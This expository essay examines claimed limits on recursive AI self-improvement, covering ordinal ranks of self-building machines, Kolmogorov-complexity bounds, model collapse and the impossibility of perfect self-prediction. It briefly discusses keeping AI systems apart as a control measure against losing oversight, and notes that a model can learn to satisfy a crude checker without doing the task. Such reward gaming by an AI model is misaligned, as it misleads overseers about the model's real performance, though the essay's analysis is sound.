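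The ladder leaves out most of mathematics, however. For example, a program could search the even numbers from 4 upward, printing `End` for each one that is the sum of two primes. If it finds one that is not, it prints a program that is not a notation. The searching program is therefore a notation exactly when Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is true. A machine that recognizes it as a notation has settled a problem that dates from 1742. Yet the program's rank is only 1, because it never prints anything but `End`, so recognizing it does not raise the rank of a machine that already recognizes `Print('End')`.

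The example adapts a trick of the logician Georg Kreisel, which *Automatic structures and the problem of natural well-orderings* (Beklemishev and Pakhomov, 2024) describes. Kreisel also proved a general theorem about this kind of insensitivity. Logicians measure the strength of a formal theory by its proof-theoretic ordinal, which closely resembles Alexander's rank. *Reflection ranks via infinitary derivations* (Pakhomov and Walsh, 2021) defines this ordinal as the least upper bound of the orderings that the theory proves well-founded. For Peano arithmetic it is ε₀. Kreisel's theorem, as stated in *A characterization of ordinal analysis* (Walsh, 2021), implies that adding a true sentence of arithmetic to a suitable theory as an axiom never changes this ordinal.

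For example, Beklemishev and Pakhomov note that Peano arithmetic keeps the same ordinal when the consistency of ZF is added as an axiom, although the enlarged theory can prove the consistency of far stronger theories. By this measure, a child that knew the answer to every question anyone has ever asked about whole numbers could score the same as a parent that knew only the basic axioms. A ceiling on such a measure is therefore little evidence of how good machines can become at mathematics, let alone engineering.

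Turing had already run into trouble when he tried to use ordinals to rank theorems by "depth". He started with a theory, added the statement that it is consistent, did the same to the resulting theory, and continued through the ordinals. A theorem that needed a larger ordinal would be deeper. But every true sentence of the form "this computation never halts" can be proved by stage ω + 1 with a suitable program to represent the ordinal, because the choice of program can encode the fact that the sentence is true. Turing wrote that his theorem was "of no value" for this reason.

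The idealization also makes the parent seem more capable than it is. Alexander argues that the proof holds even if Y would take far too much computation for X to simulate, because X never has to run Y. X pastes Y's code into another program and reasons about the result, much as Haskell programmers combine functions without executing them. This defence is sound, but it also shows how little X gains from its higher rank. The program P, which puts X ahead, amounts to "whatever my child would come up with", and X can write this down without being able to work out anything that Y would discover.

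With unlimited time, the parent X could run its child Y, accept each of Y's statements as true, and so learn all the mathematics that Y knows. X is therefore at least as knowledgeable as Y, even without the argument about ordinals. But a real parent has limited time, and a child that finds in an hour what would take its parent a thousand years is more capable in every way that matters to Good's argument.

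Alexander concedes that the child may be faster than its parent, better at solving problems and impossible for the parent to simulate in practice. Alexander claims only that knowledge must decline in the long run, and compares the process to a mathematical game in which a hydra seems to grow as the player cuts off its heads but always dies in the end.

### How long a chain can be

The decline in rank can take a very long time. A parent of rank ω could have a child of rank one billion, and a billion further generations could follow before the rank reached 0. At one generation a day, that would take more than 2.7 million years. The parent could also have given its child a rank of a trillion. The theorem puts no limit on how well any of these machines perform, so each could be much better than its parent at designing engines, drugs or computer chips.

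No other obstacle keeps chains short either. *Self-referential theories* (Alexander, 2020) shows that for any well-founded pattern that a program can list, there is a family of true theories in which each theory correctly states the code of all the others and asserts the truth of those below it. A chain of a billion theories is one such pattern.

Alexander also proved that endless chains of this kind exist if the machines' theories have no vocabulary for ordinals. The chains are impossible if the theories can express that a program is an ordinal notation and contain the basic facts about such notations. Alexander thinks a general AI would understand these concepts, which seems reasonable, since people do.

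Pakhomov and Walsh (2018), in *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis*, found a similar boundary for formal theories that extend ACA₀, a theory of whole numbers and sets of whole numbers that proves the same facts about numbers alone as Peano arithmetic. Their main result concerns sentences of the form "every set of whole numbers has this property", where the property can be stated using only whole numbers and membership in the set. One example is the claim that a given ordering of the whole numbers is well-founded. A theory is sound for these sentences if every one it proves is true. Pakhomov and Walsh showed that there is no endless sequence of such sound theories in which each proves that the next is sound for these sentences.

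The proof is a neat use of Gödel's second theorem. Let E be the statement that such a sequence exists, and reason in the theory ACA₀ + E:

1. By E, there is an endless sequence of theories T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, each of which proves the next one sound.
2. Without T₀, the rest is still an endless sequence in which each theory proves the next one sound.
3. T₀ is sound for the sentences in question, which implies that it is consistent with the true statement that this shorter sequence exists.
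4. T₀ also proves that T₁, the first theory in the shorter sequence, is sound. So it is consistent with ACA₀ that a sequence of the required kind exists.

This means that ACA₀ + E proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem it is therefore inconsistent, so E is false.

Pakhomov and Walsh then ranked each theory by its position in the order of proven soundness. For theories somewhat stronger than ACA₀, this rank equals the proof-theoretic ordinal, so the ordinal measures how far a theory can go in proving other theories sound. This is good evidence that Alexander's similar scale measures a real ability. That ability is certifying other reasoners, and a machine can have little of it and still be good at everything else.

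The result changes when theories have to prove less about each other. Many useful claims about software, such as "this program halts on every input", have the form "for every x there is a y", followed by something that a computation can check. Pakhomov and Walsh constructed an endless sequence of theories, which a program can list, where each proves that the next is sound for sentences of this form. Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay had earlier found endless sequences in which each theory proves only that the next is consistent. With one more "for every" in the sentences, no program can list such a sequence. Each theory in these sequences is still stronger than the next, since it proves the next theory's consistency, which the next theory cannot prove itself. But the sequences show that a line of machines could go on forever if each had to certify only some of what its successor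 can prove. They also matter for designs in which an AI acts only on what it can prove.

### Help from outside

Alexander points out a way around the theorem even for truthful machines. Suppose machines S and T build a child together. Each writes part of the code and keeps that part secret from the other. If they trust each other, both may know that the child is truthful, but neither knows all of its code, so it can outrank them both.

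However, if one machine had created both S and T and could work out the child's code and truthfulness from theirs, it would outrank the child by Alexander's reasoning. So would a machine that pooled everything S and T know. Alexander speculates that people worried about losing control of AI could build only one machine, or keep several strictly apart, so that no two could create a child together.

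This would be unreliable as a safety measure, because a lone machine that does not know its child to be truthful also escapes the theorem. The scale also behaves oddly in the two-parent case. Suppose that the child outranks T, and that S then shows T the missing code. T now knows both the child's code and that the child is truthful, so T outranks it. Since the child has not changed and T has only read the code, few people would say that this changed which of the two was more intelligent.

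A child can also learn things from the world after its creation that its parent never knew, and this may raise its rank. In Alexander's example, a machine accepts ε₀ as an ordinal because a mathematics professor it trusts has told it so. One objection is that a child might overtake its parent in this way. Alexander answers that the child has made only finitely many observations at any given moment, so someone could tell the parent exactly what these were before comparing the two machines. The parent would then outrank the child as before.

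This answer works only if the parent also knows that the child's conclusions from its observations are true. In the example, the parent would have to trust the professor as well. The answer also changes the comparison, because Good's argument requires the child to be more capable than the parent that built it, which had not made the child's observations. A parent that receives all of them has learned from the world too, so its higher rank does not rule out that the original parent could have built a machine that would surpass it.

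## The view that a closed system cannot add to what it contains

In Alexander's theory, a machine can outgrow its parent by learning from the world. The third position on the list turns this into a general rule, which holds that a system that receives nothing from outside can produce nothing new, however often it rewrites itself. One defense of this rule, from a 2008 mailing-list debate, measures what a system contains by the length of the shortest program that produces it. The other, which the computer scientist Hector Zenil stated as a theorem in 2026, concerns AI systems that train on their own output.

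### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of any computer output x, such as a text or a program, is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x in some fixed programming language. A million zeros have a low complexity because "print 0 a million times" is a short program. The first million digits of π do too, because a short program can calculate them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits. There are too few short programs for most strings to have one, so fewer than one string in 500 has a program at least ten bits shorter than itself.

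The choice of language makes little difference to K(x). A program written in one language will run in another if an interpreter comes with it, so switching languages changes K(x) by at most the length of the interpreter, whatever x is.

The definition sets no limit on time or memory. A program that takes a trillion years to print x counts the same as a program of the same length that takes a second.

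### Mahoney's bound

In June 2008 the programmer Matt Mahoney asked on SL4, a mailing list about future technology, whether anyone had a model of recursive self-improvement (Mahoney, 2008, *Is there a model for RSI?*). He wanted agents that work out for themselves how to become more intelligent, without outside advice or an outside test of fitness. One of the reasons he listed for doubt was that "a Turing machine cannot output a machine of greater algorithmic complexity" (also called Kolmogorov complexity).

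That September, Mahoney announced a draft paper, *A Model for Recursively Self Improving Programs*. Yampolskiy summarizes its definitions. A goal is a rule that gives every possible output a score. A program has the goal if the score of its output keeps rising as it gets more time, without reaching a maximum. Roughly, a second program improves on the first if it scores higher at some time limit and never scores lower at a longer one. A program is recursively self-improving if it outputs an improved program, which outputs a further improvement, and so on forever.

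Mahoney proved that in such a sequence the complexity of the nth program grows no faster than the logarithm of n. The derivation is short:

1. Call the versions P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on. Each is deterministic, meaning that it makes no random choices, and each receives no input except what the previous version gave it.
2. To recover Pₙ, it is enough to know P₁ and n. Run P₁ to get P₂, run P₂ to get P₃, and stop after n − 1 steps.
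3. A single program can do all this. It contains the shortest program for P₁, the number n, and a loop that takes the same number of bits, c, for every n.
4. In binary, n takes about log₂ n bits. So K(Pₙ) is at most K(P₁) + log₂ n + c, plus a small correction because the program has to mark where the number n ends.

For n of one million, log₂ n is 19.93, so the number takes 20 bits. Marking where it ends takes about ten more. A million rounds of rewriting therefore add about 20 bits, less than three characters of ordinary text, before the small corrections. To gain 100 bits this way, a program would have to go through about 10³⁰ versions.

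The bound is correct, but a machine can output a more complex machine, contrary to the slogan. Peter de Blanc, another member of the list, gave a counterexample. A machine outputs a copy of itself that differs only in having a serial number one higher. Each descendant does the same, so there are infinitely many different descendants. Only finitely many machines have a complexity no greater than the first machine's, K(P₁), so some descendant must be more complex than that. The parent of the earliest such descendant has a complexity of at most K(P₁), so it output a machine more complex than itself.

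By the same reasoning, any infinite sequence of distinct programs eventually passes every level of complexity. Mahoney's bound therefore limits how fast complexity can grow but doesn't cap it. In de Blanc's example, though, only the serial number grows. McCabe (2008), in *Re: Is there a model for RSI?*, accepted the counterexample but thought it missed the point, because Kolmogorov complexity "isn't really what we care about". A billion PCs are probably not vastly more complex than one PC, since "a billion of these" is a short description, but they can do far more work.

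Mahoney's own definitions support McCabe. They measure improvement by the score a program reaches in a given time, and Mahoney said when he announced the draft that he had written a "rather trivial" program that met them. A program can improve endlessly in this sense and still satisfy the logarithmic bound.

### Complexity and capability

Random noise has the highest complexity. A program that copies a file of coin tosses into its memory becomes much more complex but no more intelligent. Yudkowsky's 2008 post *Complexity and Intelligence* bases its reply to the whole argument on this fact. A few million random changes to a program would raise its complexity quickly, but changes that all served one purpose would raise it less, because a description of the purpose could replace a list of the changes.

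Simple programs can also produce intricate things. Yudkowsky imagined a program that simulates the evolution of 10⁴⁴ organisms, one estimate of how many creatures have ever lived on Earth, and prints the winner of their competition. The winner may have a far more elaborate biology than the first organisms, but its complexity is no greater than that of the program.

A real example is AlphaZero, which DeepMind, Google's AI company, built in 2017. It was given the rules of Go, chess and shogi but no human games. It began with random moves and became stronger than the best existing programs by playing against itself. Suppose its random choices come from a fixed list generated by a short formula, as is usual in computing. The run is then deterministic, and the player after ten million games follows from the training program and the number 10,000,000, which takes 24 bits. By Kolmogorov's measure,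 this player is hardly different from the one after a single game, though it would beat that earlier player every time. The difference between them is the extra computation done in training, which K(x) does not measure.

The complexity argument has one better piece of evidence, which comes from Turing's proof about the halting problem. The proof takes a supposed solver and adds a few lines to make a program, G, on which the solver fails. Complexity therefore does limit a mathematical ability here, because a solver can be right about every program up to a certain length only if that length is at most its own complexity plus a small constant. So a closed system seems to need bits from the world before it can deal with longer programs.

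Yudkowsky pointed out that the inference runs in the wrong direction, because a solver for long programs must be complex but a complex program need not be a good solver. The limit is also so far above what real programs achieve that a closed system can improve a great deal before it gets near it. Yudkowsky said he would "drop dead of shock" if a 500-state Turing machine solved the halting problem for every machine with up to 50 states.

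Giving the system outside input would not help much either. With unlimited memory, a closed system could list every possible experience of a given length, together with its own reaction to each, and its complexity would hardly change. The list would include any proof that the system could receive from outside and recognize as valid. To get past the limit, the system would need an outside source that happened to give correct answers about halting, and would have to trust it without any justification. Humans have no such source. Yudkowsky conceded that a mind without senses could never work out, for example, the longest time that a halting Turing machine with 100 states can run, but probably no one else could either.

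The complexity argument does hold for facts about the world, which a sealed system cannot produce. If someone tosses a coin in another room, a sealed AI cannot find out how it landed by building a cleverer successor. Much of engineering and medicine depends on facts like this, such as the strength of a new alloy or the side effects of a drug.

But Good's machine is not a closed system. That restriction comes from Mahoney, who wrote in a message quoted in *Re: A model of RSI* (Denis, 2008) that recursive self-improvement must not use outside information that was unavailable at the start. He therefore excluded machine learning, human education, evolution and economic development, which cover most of the ways in which anything has become more capable. Mahoney had also estimated that about 10⁷ bits of genetic information produce a brain that can learn 10⁹ bits of knowledge. If so, a person can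 learn a hundred times as much from the world as their genes supply.

### Yampolskiy's proof by contradiction

Another entry on Mahoney's list needs no measure of complexity. If an agent could reliably produce or test a more intelligent agent, Mahoney wrote, "it would already be that smart". Yampolskiy turned the claim about producing one into a proof by contradiction:

1. Let R be a program that cannot solve a certain problem X.
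2. Suppose that R modifies its own code and can then solve X.
3. R made the modification itself, so the modification could be part of R's way of solving X.
4. R could therefore solve X all along, which contradicts line 1. So R cannot make a modification that would let it solve X.

The proof depends on what "can solve" means. If it means that R would eventually find a solution given unlimited time and memory, possibly by writing other programs, then the proof is valid but shows only that building descendants does not enlarge the set of problems that R and its descendants will eventually solve. By this standard, a beginner's program that searches every possible continuation already plays perfect chess, even though it would take far longer than the age of the universe to choose its first move.

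"Can solve" might instead mean "can solve within a deadline", which is what matters to anyone who uses the program or competes with it. The contradiction then disappears. Suppose R needs ten hours for each problem of some type and the deadline is one hour. R spends 100 hours writing a new version that needs only one minute. Even if the rewriting counts as part of R's own solution, R took 100 hours and one minute, so R still could not solve the problem in an hour.

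The rewrite was a waste of time for a single problem, because R would have finished in ten hours without it. For 1,000 problems, it cuts the total from 10,000 hours to about 117.

Yudkowsky compared the idea that a builder must be as intelligent as what it builds to the claim that "Einstein's mother must have been one heck of a physicist".

Mahoney's claim also covered testing, where it fails for a different reason. Some problems are hard to solve but easy to check. Earlier in the thread that McCabe joined, Mahoney (2008) gave examples, including proving theorems and factoring the product of two 1,000-digit primes. A parent that cannot factor such a number can still find out whether its child can by multiplying the child's factors together.

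Mahoney saw two difficulties. A game like chess stops being useful as a test once the players have solved it. And nobody had proved that factoring is hard, so a success would show only that the solver had done better than everyone who had tried. The second difficulty does not support the view that there is a limit, because a machine that outdoes everyone who has tried, including its parent, is the kind of successor that Good had in mind.

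### Model collapse

Unlike Mahoney's bound, the argument from model collapse implies that a closed system gets worse. It concerns generative models, which learn how often different things occur in their training data and produce new examples with similar frequencies. Language models do this with text. If each model trains only on the previous one's output, each generation's errors pass to the next.

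A bag of ten different sentences is enough to show the main effect. A very simple model memorizes the sentences and "writes" ten new ones by drawing one at random, copying it and putting it back, ten times. The copies become the next bag.

By chance, the model draws some sentences more than once and others never. On average, about 6.5 of the ten sentences end up in the second bag. The rest are lost permanently, because later models draw only from the copies.

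One measure of diversity is the chance that two random draws from the same bag, with replacement, give different sentences. In the first bag this is 90%. In a new bag of N sentences, the two draws pick the same slip with probability 1/N. Otherwise they pick two slips that the model filled independently from the old bag. Each generation therefore multiplies the expected diversity by 1 − 1/N. With ten sentences, it falls to 81% after one generation, 31% after ten and less than half a percent after fifty. Eventually the bag contains ten copies of one sentence, determined by chance alone. This is a fixed point of the process, so further copying changes nothing.

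Rare items tend to disappear first. In a sample of 1,000, an item that makes up a thousandth of the data has a 37% chance of not appearing. For an item that makes up a hundredth, the chance is about one in 23,000.

The speed depends on the sample size. With a million sentences, diversity takes almost 700,000 generations to halve. Real models also make errors unrelated to sampling, so they can deteriorate much faster. In 2023 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues named the phenomenon and reported that models trained repeatedly on generated data lost diversity, starting with rare cases.

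### Zenil's theorem

Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs*, set out to prove that collapse must happen to any system that improves itself in the way the intelligence explosion requires. P is the distribution of authentic data, such as everything that humans have written, and Qₜ is the distribution that the model has learned by generation t. A share αₜ of the next training set is new data from P, and the model writes the rest. The training distribution is therefore

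αₜP + (1 − αₜ)Qₜ.

Zenil first proves that if αₜ is a positive constant and every model fits its training distribution perfectly, the sequence converges to P. The trouble therefore comes from finite samples, imperfect fitting and a lack of fresh data.

According to the theorem, if there is no fresh data, the model's expected entropy (how widely its probability is spread) falls in each generation until little or no variety is left. The proof is a general version of the bag of sentences, and it assumes that the model has enough capacity to overfit, meaning that it reproduces its sample instead of generalizing from it. A language model that has learned some grammar can write sentences that were not in its training set, so it loses variety more slowly than the bag does.

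The more realistic case is one in which αₜ dwindles to nothing. Here Zenil follows the model's average, μₜ, and compares it with the true average μ. Each generation moves a fraction αₜ of the way back towards μ and adds a random error:

μₜ₊₁ = (1 − αₜ)μₜ + αₜμ + error.

If αₜ stays at 1%, the variance of μₜ levels off at about 50 times that of a single error, where the pull towards the truth balances the errors. If αₜ is zero, nothing pulls the average back, so the variance keeps growing and reaches 10,000 times that of a single error after 10,000 generations. As αₜ approaches zero, the process becomes more like the second case. Zenil argues that a group of models training on one another's output does no better, because the group as a whole is still a closed loop.

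Zenil calls the decline of αₜ the "autonomy requirement" of the intelligence explosion, but Good's argument does not require it. An AI that designs its successors without human help can still run experiments, read new measurements and test its designs. If data from those sources count as outside data, αₜ does not have to fall to zero.

A shrinking share of fresh data does not force collapse by itself, so the theorem also needs a stronger condition. If every fit is exact, an error in the first model persists only if the shares add up to a finite total. With a share of 1/(t + 2) in generation t, the sum grows without limit and the error shrinks to zero. With 1/(t + 2)², the sum is finite and half of the error remains forever. The drift in the average does persist under a slowly shrinking share if the random error stays the same size in every generation, which depends on how much data each model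 trains on.

A more basic problem is that the theorem measures how well the model matches P. This is the right standard for a model meant to imitate human writing, but a system that surpasses people has to depart from what people do, as AlphaZero's style of play did. Lower entropy can also be a sign of progress, since a strong player spreads its choices over fewer moves than a beginner.

Zenil supports the theorem with the data processing inequality, a result in information theory. If Z depends on X only through Y, then Z contains no more information about X than Y does. So a model that trains only on its predecessor's output cannot recover facts about P that the predecessor has lost. This is true, and it is the same point as the example of the coin in the other room. But the inequality, like Kolmogorov complexity, does not account for computation. People value proofs even though a proof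 contains, in this sense, no information that was not already in the axioms.

### Mixing in real data

By the time Zenil's paper appeared, other researchers had spent two years arguing about how much real data is enough. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) reported that collapse does not occur if generated data are added to the original data instead of replacing them. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extended the finding to a broader class of statistical models. A simple case explains the number in its title.

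Suppose that each model only has to estimate an average, and that each batch of data gives the average of its source with a random error of variance s². The first batch is real, and each later batch comes from the latest model. If every model trains on the newest batch alone, the errors pile up, and the variance after t generations is t × s². If every model trains on all the batches so far, the newest batch is only one of t, so its error shifts the estimate by 1/t of its size and adds only s²/t² to the variance. The total is

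s² × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …),

which never exceeds s² × π²/6, or about 1.64 s². After 100 generations the variance is 100 s² with replacement and 1.64 s² with accumulation. Yet real data make up only a hundredth of the accumulated set by then, and their share goes on falling towards zero.

This case falls outside Zenil's theorem because the training set still contains the original data and the output of all earlier models, whereas the theorem allows only new data and the latest model's output. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) makes the general point that keeping the share of real data above zero is sufficient to prevent collapse but not necessary.

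*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) seems to contradict all this, largely because it defines collapse differently. It compares training on mixed data with training on an equal amount of real data, while *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* examines whether error grows without limit. *Strong Model Collapse* found that collapse generally persists in mixed data unless the generated share approaches zero, and that it is worse in larger models when the generated data differ significantly from the real data. The averaging example fits both papers' findings. With accumulation, the variance never exceeds 1.64 s², but 100 batches of real data would have reduced it to s²/100, about 164 times smaller.

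*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proved that collapse is inevitable under pure replacement in a Gaussian model, where the data follow a bell curve. It also concluded that keeping even 1% real data qualitatively changes the outcome, and that larger batches cannot replace real data. This is because, as in the 1% case of Zenil's equation, any constant pull towards the truth, however weak, keeps the error finite.

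So a system that trains partly on its own output does not necessarily get worse, but it does not improve in any of these results either. In the averaging example, no later model is expected to do better than the first, which trained on real data alone.

### Checks on what the model produces

AlphaZero did improve on its own output, because the rules of the game determined who had won. It learned to choose moves that did better in its searches and games, whereas the model with the bag of sentences copied its past output indiscriminately.

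AlphaZero is a closed system by Mahoney's standard, because the rules are part of the program it starts with. By Zenil's, it has an outside source of truth, and Zenil's paper exempts systems whose ground truth is "strictly encoded in a formal, executable environment". This exemption is large, covering games, proofs that a computer can check, and programs that must meet an exact specification. Zenil's remedy for collapse is to have AI systems construct and run programs instead of only predicting the programs' output. Many AI systems already write and run code, including coding agents that edit themselves and test the result.

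Zenil doubts that checks can help in other cases. No perfect check exists for open-ended reasoning or claims about the physical world. If the checker is itself a learned model, it can collapse too, and if it is a crude rule, the system will learn to satisfy the rule without doing the task.

However, even an imperfect check can improve a model's answers. Suppose a model answers 30% of questions correctly, and a checker accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Of every 100 answers, it accepts 27 right ones and 14 wrong ones, so about 66% of the accepted answers are right. If the next model learns to match that accuracy, and the checker's mistakes are independent from round to round, about 90% of the accepted answers will be right in the next round and over 97% in the one after that.

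If the checker instead makes the same mistakes every time, the 14 wrong answers that passed once will always pass, and the model stays at 66% however many rounds it trains. If the model also searches for new answers that the checker wrongly accepts, it can get worse. Similarly, if a set of software tests always misses the same bug, running the tests more often does not help, but adding a test that catches the bug does.

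## The view that a mind cannot fully model itself

An AI that rewrites itself seems to need an accurate self-model, since otherwise it cannot know which changes will help. According to the fourth position, no mind can have a complete one, because it would need models within models without end. This argument runs together four claims:

- A system cannot contain a complete description of itself.
- A system cannot simulate itself exactly within its own memory and time.
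- A system cannot predict its own choices.
- A system becomes harder to understand faster than it becomes more intelligent, so it eventually loses the ability to understand itself.

The claim about descriptions is false. The claims about simulation and prediction are true in a restricted form, and nobody has properly tested the claim about understanding.

### Containing a description

A text cannot contain a complete copy of itself with anything left over, because the copy would be shorter than the original. But a description does not have to be a literal copy. This program, in the language Python, prints its own text exactly:

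```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

Programmers call such a program a quine. The first line stores a template for the whole program under the name `s`. The template has a gap, marked `%r`, where it would otherwise have to contain itself. (The `\n` stands for a line break and `%%` for a single percent sign.) The second line puts the template, in quotation marks, into its own gap and prints the result. The template has 20 characters and the program has 40, so the description fits inside the program, which can still reconstruct every character of itself.

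In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann found the same solution for physical machines. He imagined a machine floating among an almost unlimited supply of parts. It has a constructor that builds whatever a blueprint describes, a copier that duplicates blueprints without interpreting them, and a controller. It also carries a tape with a blueprint of these three units, but not of the tape. Zhang and colleagues describe how it reproduces:

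1. The controller has the copier make two copies of the blueprint.
2. The constructor follows one copy and builds a new constructor, copier and controller.
3. The controller attaches the other copy to the new machine and releases it.

The machine uses the blueprint twice, once as instructions and once as a text to copy, so it never needs a blueprint of the blueprint. Living cells use their DNA in both ways. If an engineer adds a fourth unit to the machine and a description of that unit to the blueprint, all the machine's descendants inherit it.

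An AI can get its own source code by the method of Kleene's theorem or by opening a file. A full description of a trained system also includes billions of numbers set by training. Zhang and colleagues argue that a system can represent these numbers only approximately, and that the errors will build up as it repeatedly refers to itself. But a computer stores each number as a fixed string of bits, which it can copy perfectly.

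They also point out that the numbers would not fit into the amount of text a language model can read at once, and that there is no established evidence that deployed models can read or change their own. This is a better objection, but it concerns the access developers give a model. With permission, a model could use ordinary software to inspect the file piece by piece, though it would still be far from understanding the numbers.

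### Exact simulation

Yampolskiy argues that a system would need all of its memory to model itself, which leaves no room to record the result. If it writes the result to external memory, that memory becomes part of the system and also needs modelling.

Counting states makes the argument precise. A machine with M bits of memory can be in 2ᴹ states. A model that distinguishes all of these states needs M bits, which fills the memory. The simulator needs at least one more bit to track its own work, so the machine cannot hold both the model and this extra bit.

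Time sets a similar limit. As Yampolskiy puts it, "An agent cannot predict what it will think without thinking it first." Suppose a program starts by simulating itself from its own first step, and each simulated step takes ten real ones. After a million real steps, the program has simulated 100,000 steps of its own run. Within those, the simulated program has simulated 10,000 steps of itself, and so on down to a level that has run a single step. The regress is therefore finite at any moment, but the simulation falls further behind as the program runs. The program can't compute what it does at step one million until it reaches step ten million. Even if each simulated step took only one real step, the simulation would never get ahead.

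These limits apply to a system simulating all of itself exactly, step by step, but a shorter simulation is possible. Zhang and colleagues use Kleene's theorem to construct a program that simulates its own source code for at most T steps, where the programmer can choose any T. The simulation takes longer than T steps, but the program doesn't have to finish within T steps.

A system also does not need to simulate its own simulating to improve itself. If an AI gets access to a second, larger computer, the combined system cannot simulate itself exactly, as Yampolskiy says, but it can simulate the original AI, the one being improved. Software developers do much the same when they run a new version of a program on a separate test machine.

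### Predicting one's own choices

Suppose an agent has to turn left or right. It first runs some procedure to predict which way it will turn, and then turns the other way. If the procedure never finishes, there is no prediction. So no procedure the agent can run before choosing will predict its choice correctly. This is diagonalization again, and such an agent is as easy to program as the candidate that defeated the gate.

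The argument has a long history in debates about free will. Takács traces it to two 1950 papers in which the philosopher Karl Popper derived the impossibility of self-prediction from Gödel's work. The brain researcher Donald MacKay credited Popper with the basic point and illustrated it in *Need Human Choice Imply Physical Indeterminateness?*, where an observer who knows everything about your brain predicts whether you will choose porridge or prunes for breakfast. If you read the prediction, your brain changes, so the prediction rests on outdated information. If the observer revises the prediction to allow for this change, reading the revised version changes your brain again, and so on indefinitely. MacKay accepted that the observer could still be right by not telling you the prediction. He returned to the subject in a 1960 paper, *On the Logical Indeterminacy of a Free Choice*.

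MacKay's regress does not always go on forever. Suppose a traffic service announces a prediction of the share of drivers who will use a bridge, and the share who then use it is 80% minus half the predicted figure. A prediction of 80% would lead to 40%. If the service used each result as its next prediction, the following results would be 60%, 50%, 55% and so on, approaching 53⅓%. This is a fixed point, so if the service announces 53⅓%, the prediction comes true.

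A person determined to defy every prediction has no fixed point, meaning no prediction that stays true once they learn it. They eat prunes if the prediction is "porridge" and porridge if it is "prunes". But someone who just likes porridge can read the prediction "porridge" and eat it anyway. Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, also rejects the general claim that a prediction cannot allow for the effect of someone learning it. Engineers who design adaptive control systems routinely deal with such effects.

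Scriven's *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965) showed that a chooser can defeat a prediction even if the predictor never announces it. Suppose the chooser wants to prove the predictor wrong, has all the predictor's information, and can work out what follows from it before choosing. If that information implied a prediction, the chooser would work it out and make it false by doing something else. The information must therefore imply either a false prediction or none.

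The condition that the chooser can finish the calculation in time is hard to meet. If the predictor and the chooser work by simulating each other, each needs more steps than the other, so they cannot both finish. A predictor with a faster computer, or with a fact the chooser lacks, may well get the answer right.

Wolpert proved the most general result, which concerns "inference devices". An inference device consists of two functions of u, the entire history of the universe. X(u) is how someone sets up the device, including the question they ask it, and Y(u) is its answer, yes or no. The device infers a quantity Γ if, for every value γ that Γ can take, there is a setup x such that, in every possible history where X(u) = x, the device answers yes exactly when Γ(u) = γ.

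No device can infer its own answer, because that would require a setup in which it answers yes exactly when its answer is no. This is true under any laws of physics and no matter how powerful the device is. It applies to observation and memory as well as prediction, even if the device receives the correct value as an input. The limit therefore has little to do with intelligence. Nobody, however intelligent, can correctly answer yes or no to "Will you answer no to this question?"

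Wolpert's other basic theorem is that two devices cannot infer each other if every setup of one is compatible with every setup of the other:

1. Suppose Alice can infer Bob's answer. Then she has a setup in which her answer always equals his.
2. Suppose Bob can infer Alice's answer. Then he has a setup in which his answer is always the opposite of hers.
3. Some possible history contains both setups. In that history the two answers are both equal and opposite, which is impossible.

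Another system may be able to answer the question that a given device cannot answer correctly, as long as the device cannot also infer that system's answer. *Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007), which presents an earlier version of the theory, compares these results to the halting theorem. Like that theorem, they show that no device can be guaranteed to be right about everything. An AI that cannot predict how it will answer a trick question can still estimate how many of the next 1,000 programming problems it will solve.

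Certainty about one's own choices can get in the way of making them. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes an agent that can take either $5 or $10 and calculates how much it can expect to get if it takes each. If it is already certain that it will take the $5, it gives taking the $10 a probability of zero, so the calculation for the $10 requires dividing zero by zero.

An agent that relies on proofs can choose the worse option because of what it proves about its own choice. In an example from Demski and Garrabrant, an agent choosing between $5 and $10 searches for a proof that one option pays more than the other. By Löb's theorem, with enough time it will prove "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get nothing", so it takes the $5. The statement about the $10 is then true, but only because the agent doesn't take the $10, and a conditional with a false first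 half is always true. An agent that stays uncertain about its choice while it compares the options at least avoids dividing by zero when it calculates their expected payoffs.

### Whether understanding falls behind

Yampolskiy's "Munchausen obstacle" is a system's inability to lift itself by its own bootstraps. Just as a squirrel cannot understand how a squirrel's brain works, perhaps no mind is intelligent enough to understand itself. Yampolskiy adds that the intelligence needed to understand a system may grow exponentially with the system's complexity. An AI might then understand itself completely at first but lose that ability as it improves.

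Yampolskiy offers this idea as speculation. In *Gödel Agent*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024) repeat it as a possible limitation of their own system, a program that uses a language model to rewrite its own code. They note that nobody has thoroughly explored when an agent would become unable to understand itself.

The argument depends on how fast a system's capability grows compared with the difficulty of understanding it. Suppose each generation is 50% more capable than the last but twice as hard to understand. After ten generations, capability has grown about 58-fold and difficulty 1,024-fold. A system that started with just enough ability to understand itself would then have about 6% of the ability it needed. If difficulty also grew by 50% per generation, the system would always have just enough. Yampolskiy gives no evidence for either pair of rates.

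How hard a system is to understand depends on its organisation as well as its size. A system of 1,000 parts has 499,500 interacting pairs if every part can affect every other, but only 2,000 if each part interacts with four others. Doubling the number of parts roughly quadruples the first figure but only doubles the second. Difficulty would grow exponentially only if large combinations of parts behaved in ways that nobody could work out from smaller combinations. Some systems may be like this, but engineers try to avoid building them.

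Yampolskiy also mentions that humans have access to their own "source code", DNA, but still do not understand how it produces their intelligence. This is weak evidence about AI, because a biologist cannot copy a person's brain, change one part and run both versions on the same problem. Yampolskiy lists copying, editing and inspecting its own low-level parts among the advantages an AI would have over human programmers.

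To test Yampolskiy's conjecture, researchers would need a measure of self-understanding, such as how accurately a system predicts the effect of a change to its own code or training. They could give this task to increasingly capable systems, each with the same computing time. If accuracy fell as capability rose, that would support the conjecture. Each system should also make predictions about another system of the same size, because otherwise researchers could not tell whether self-reference or complexity alone caused the decline.

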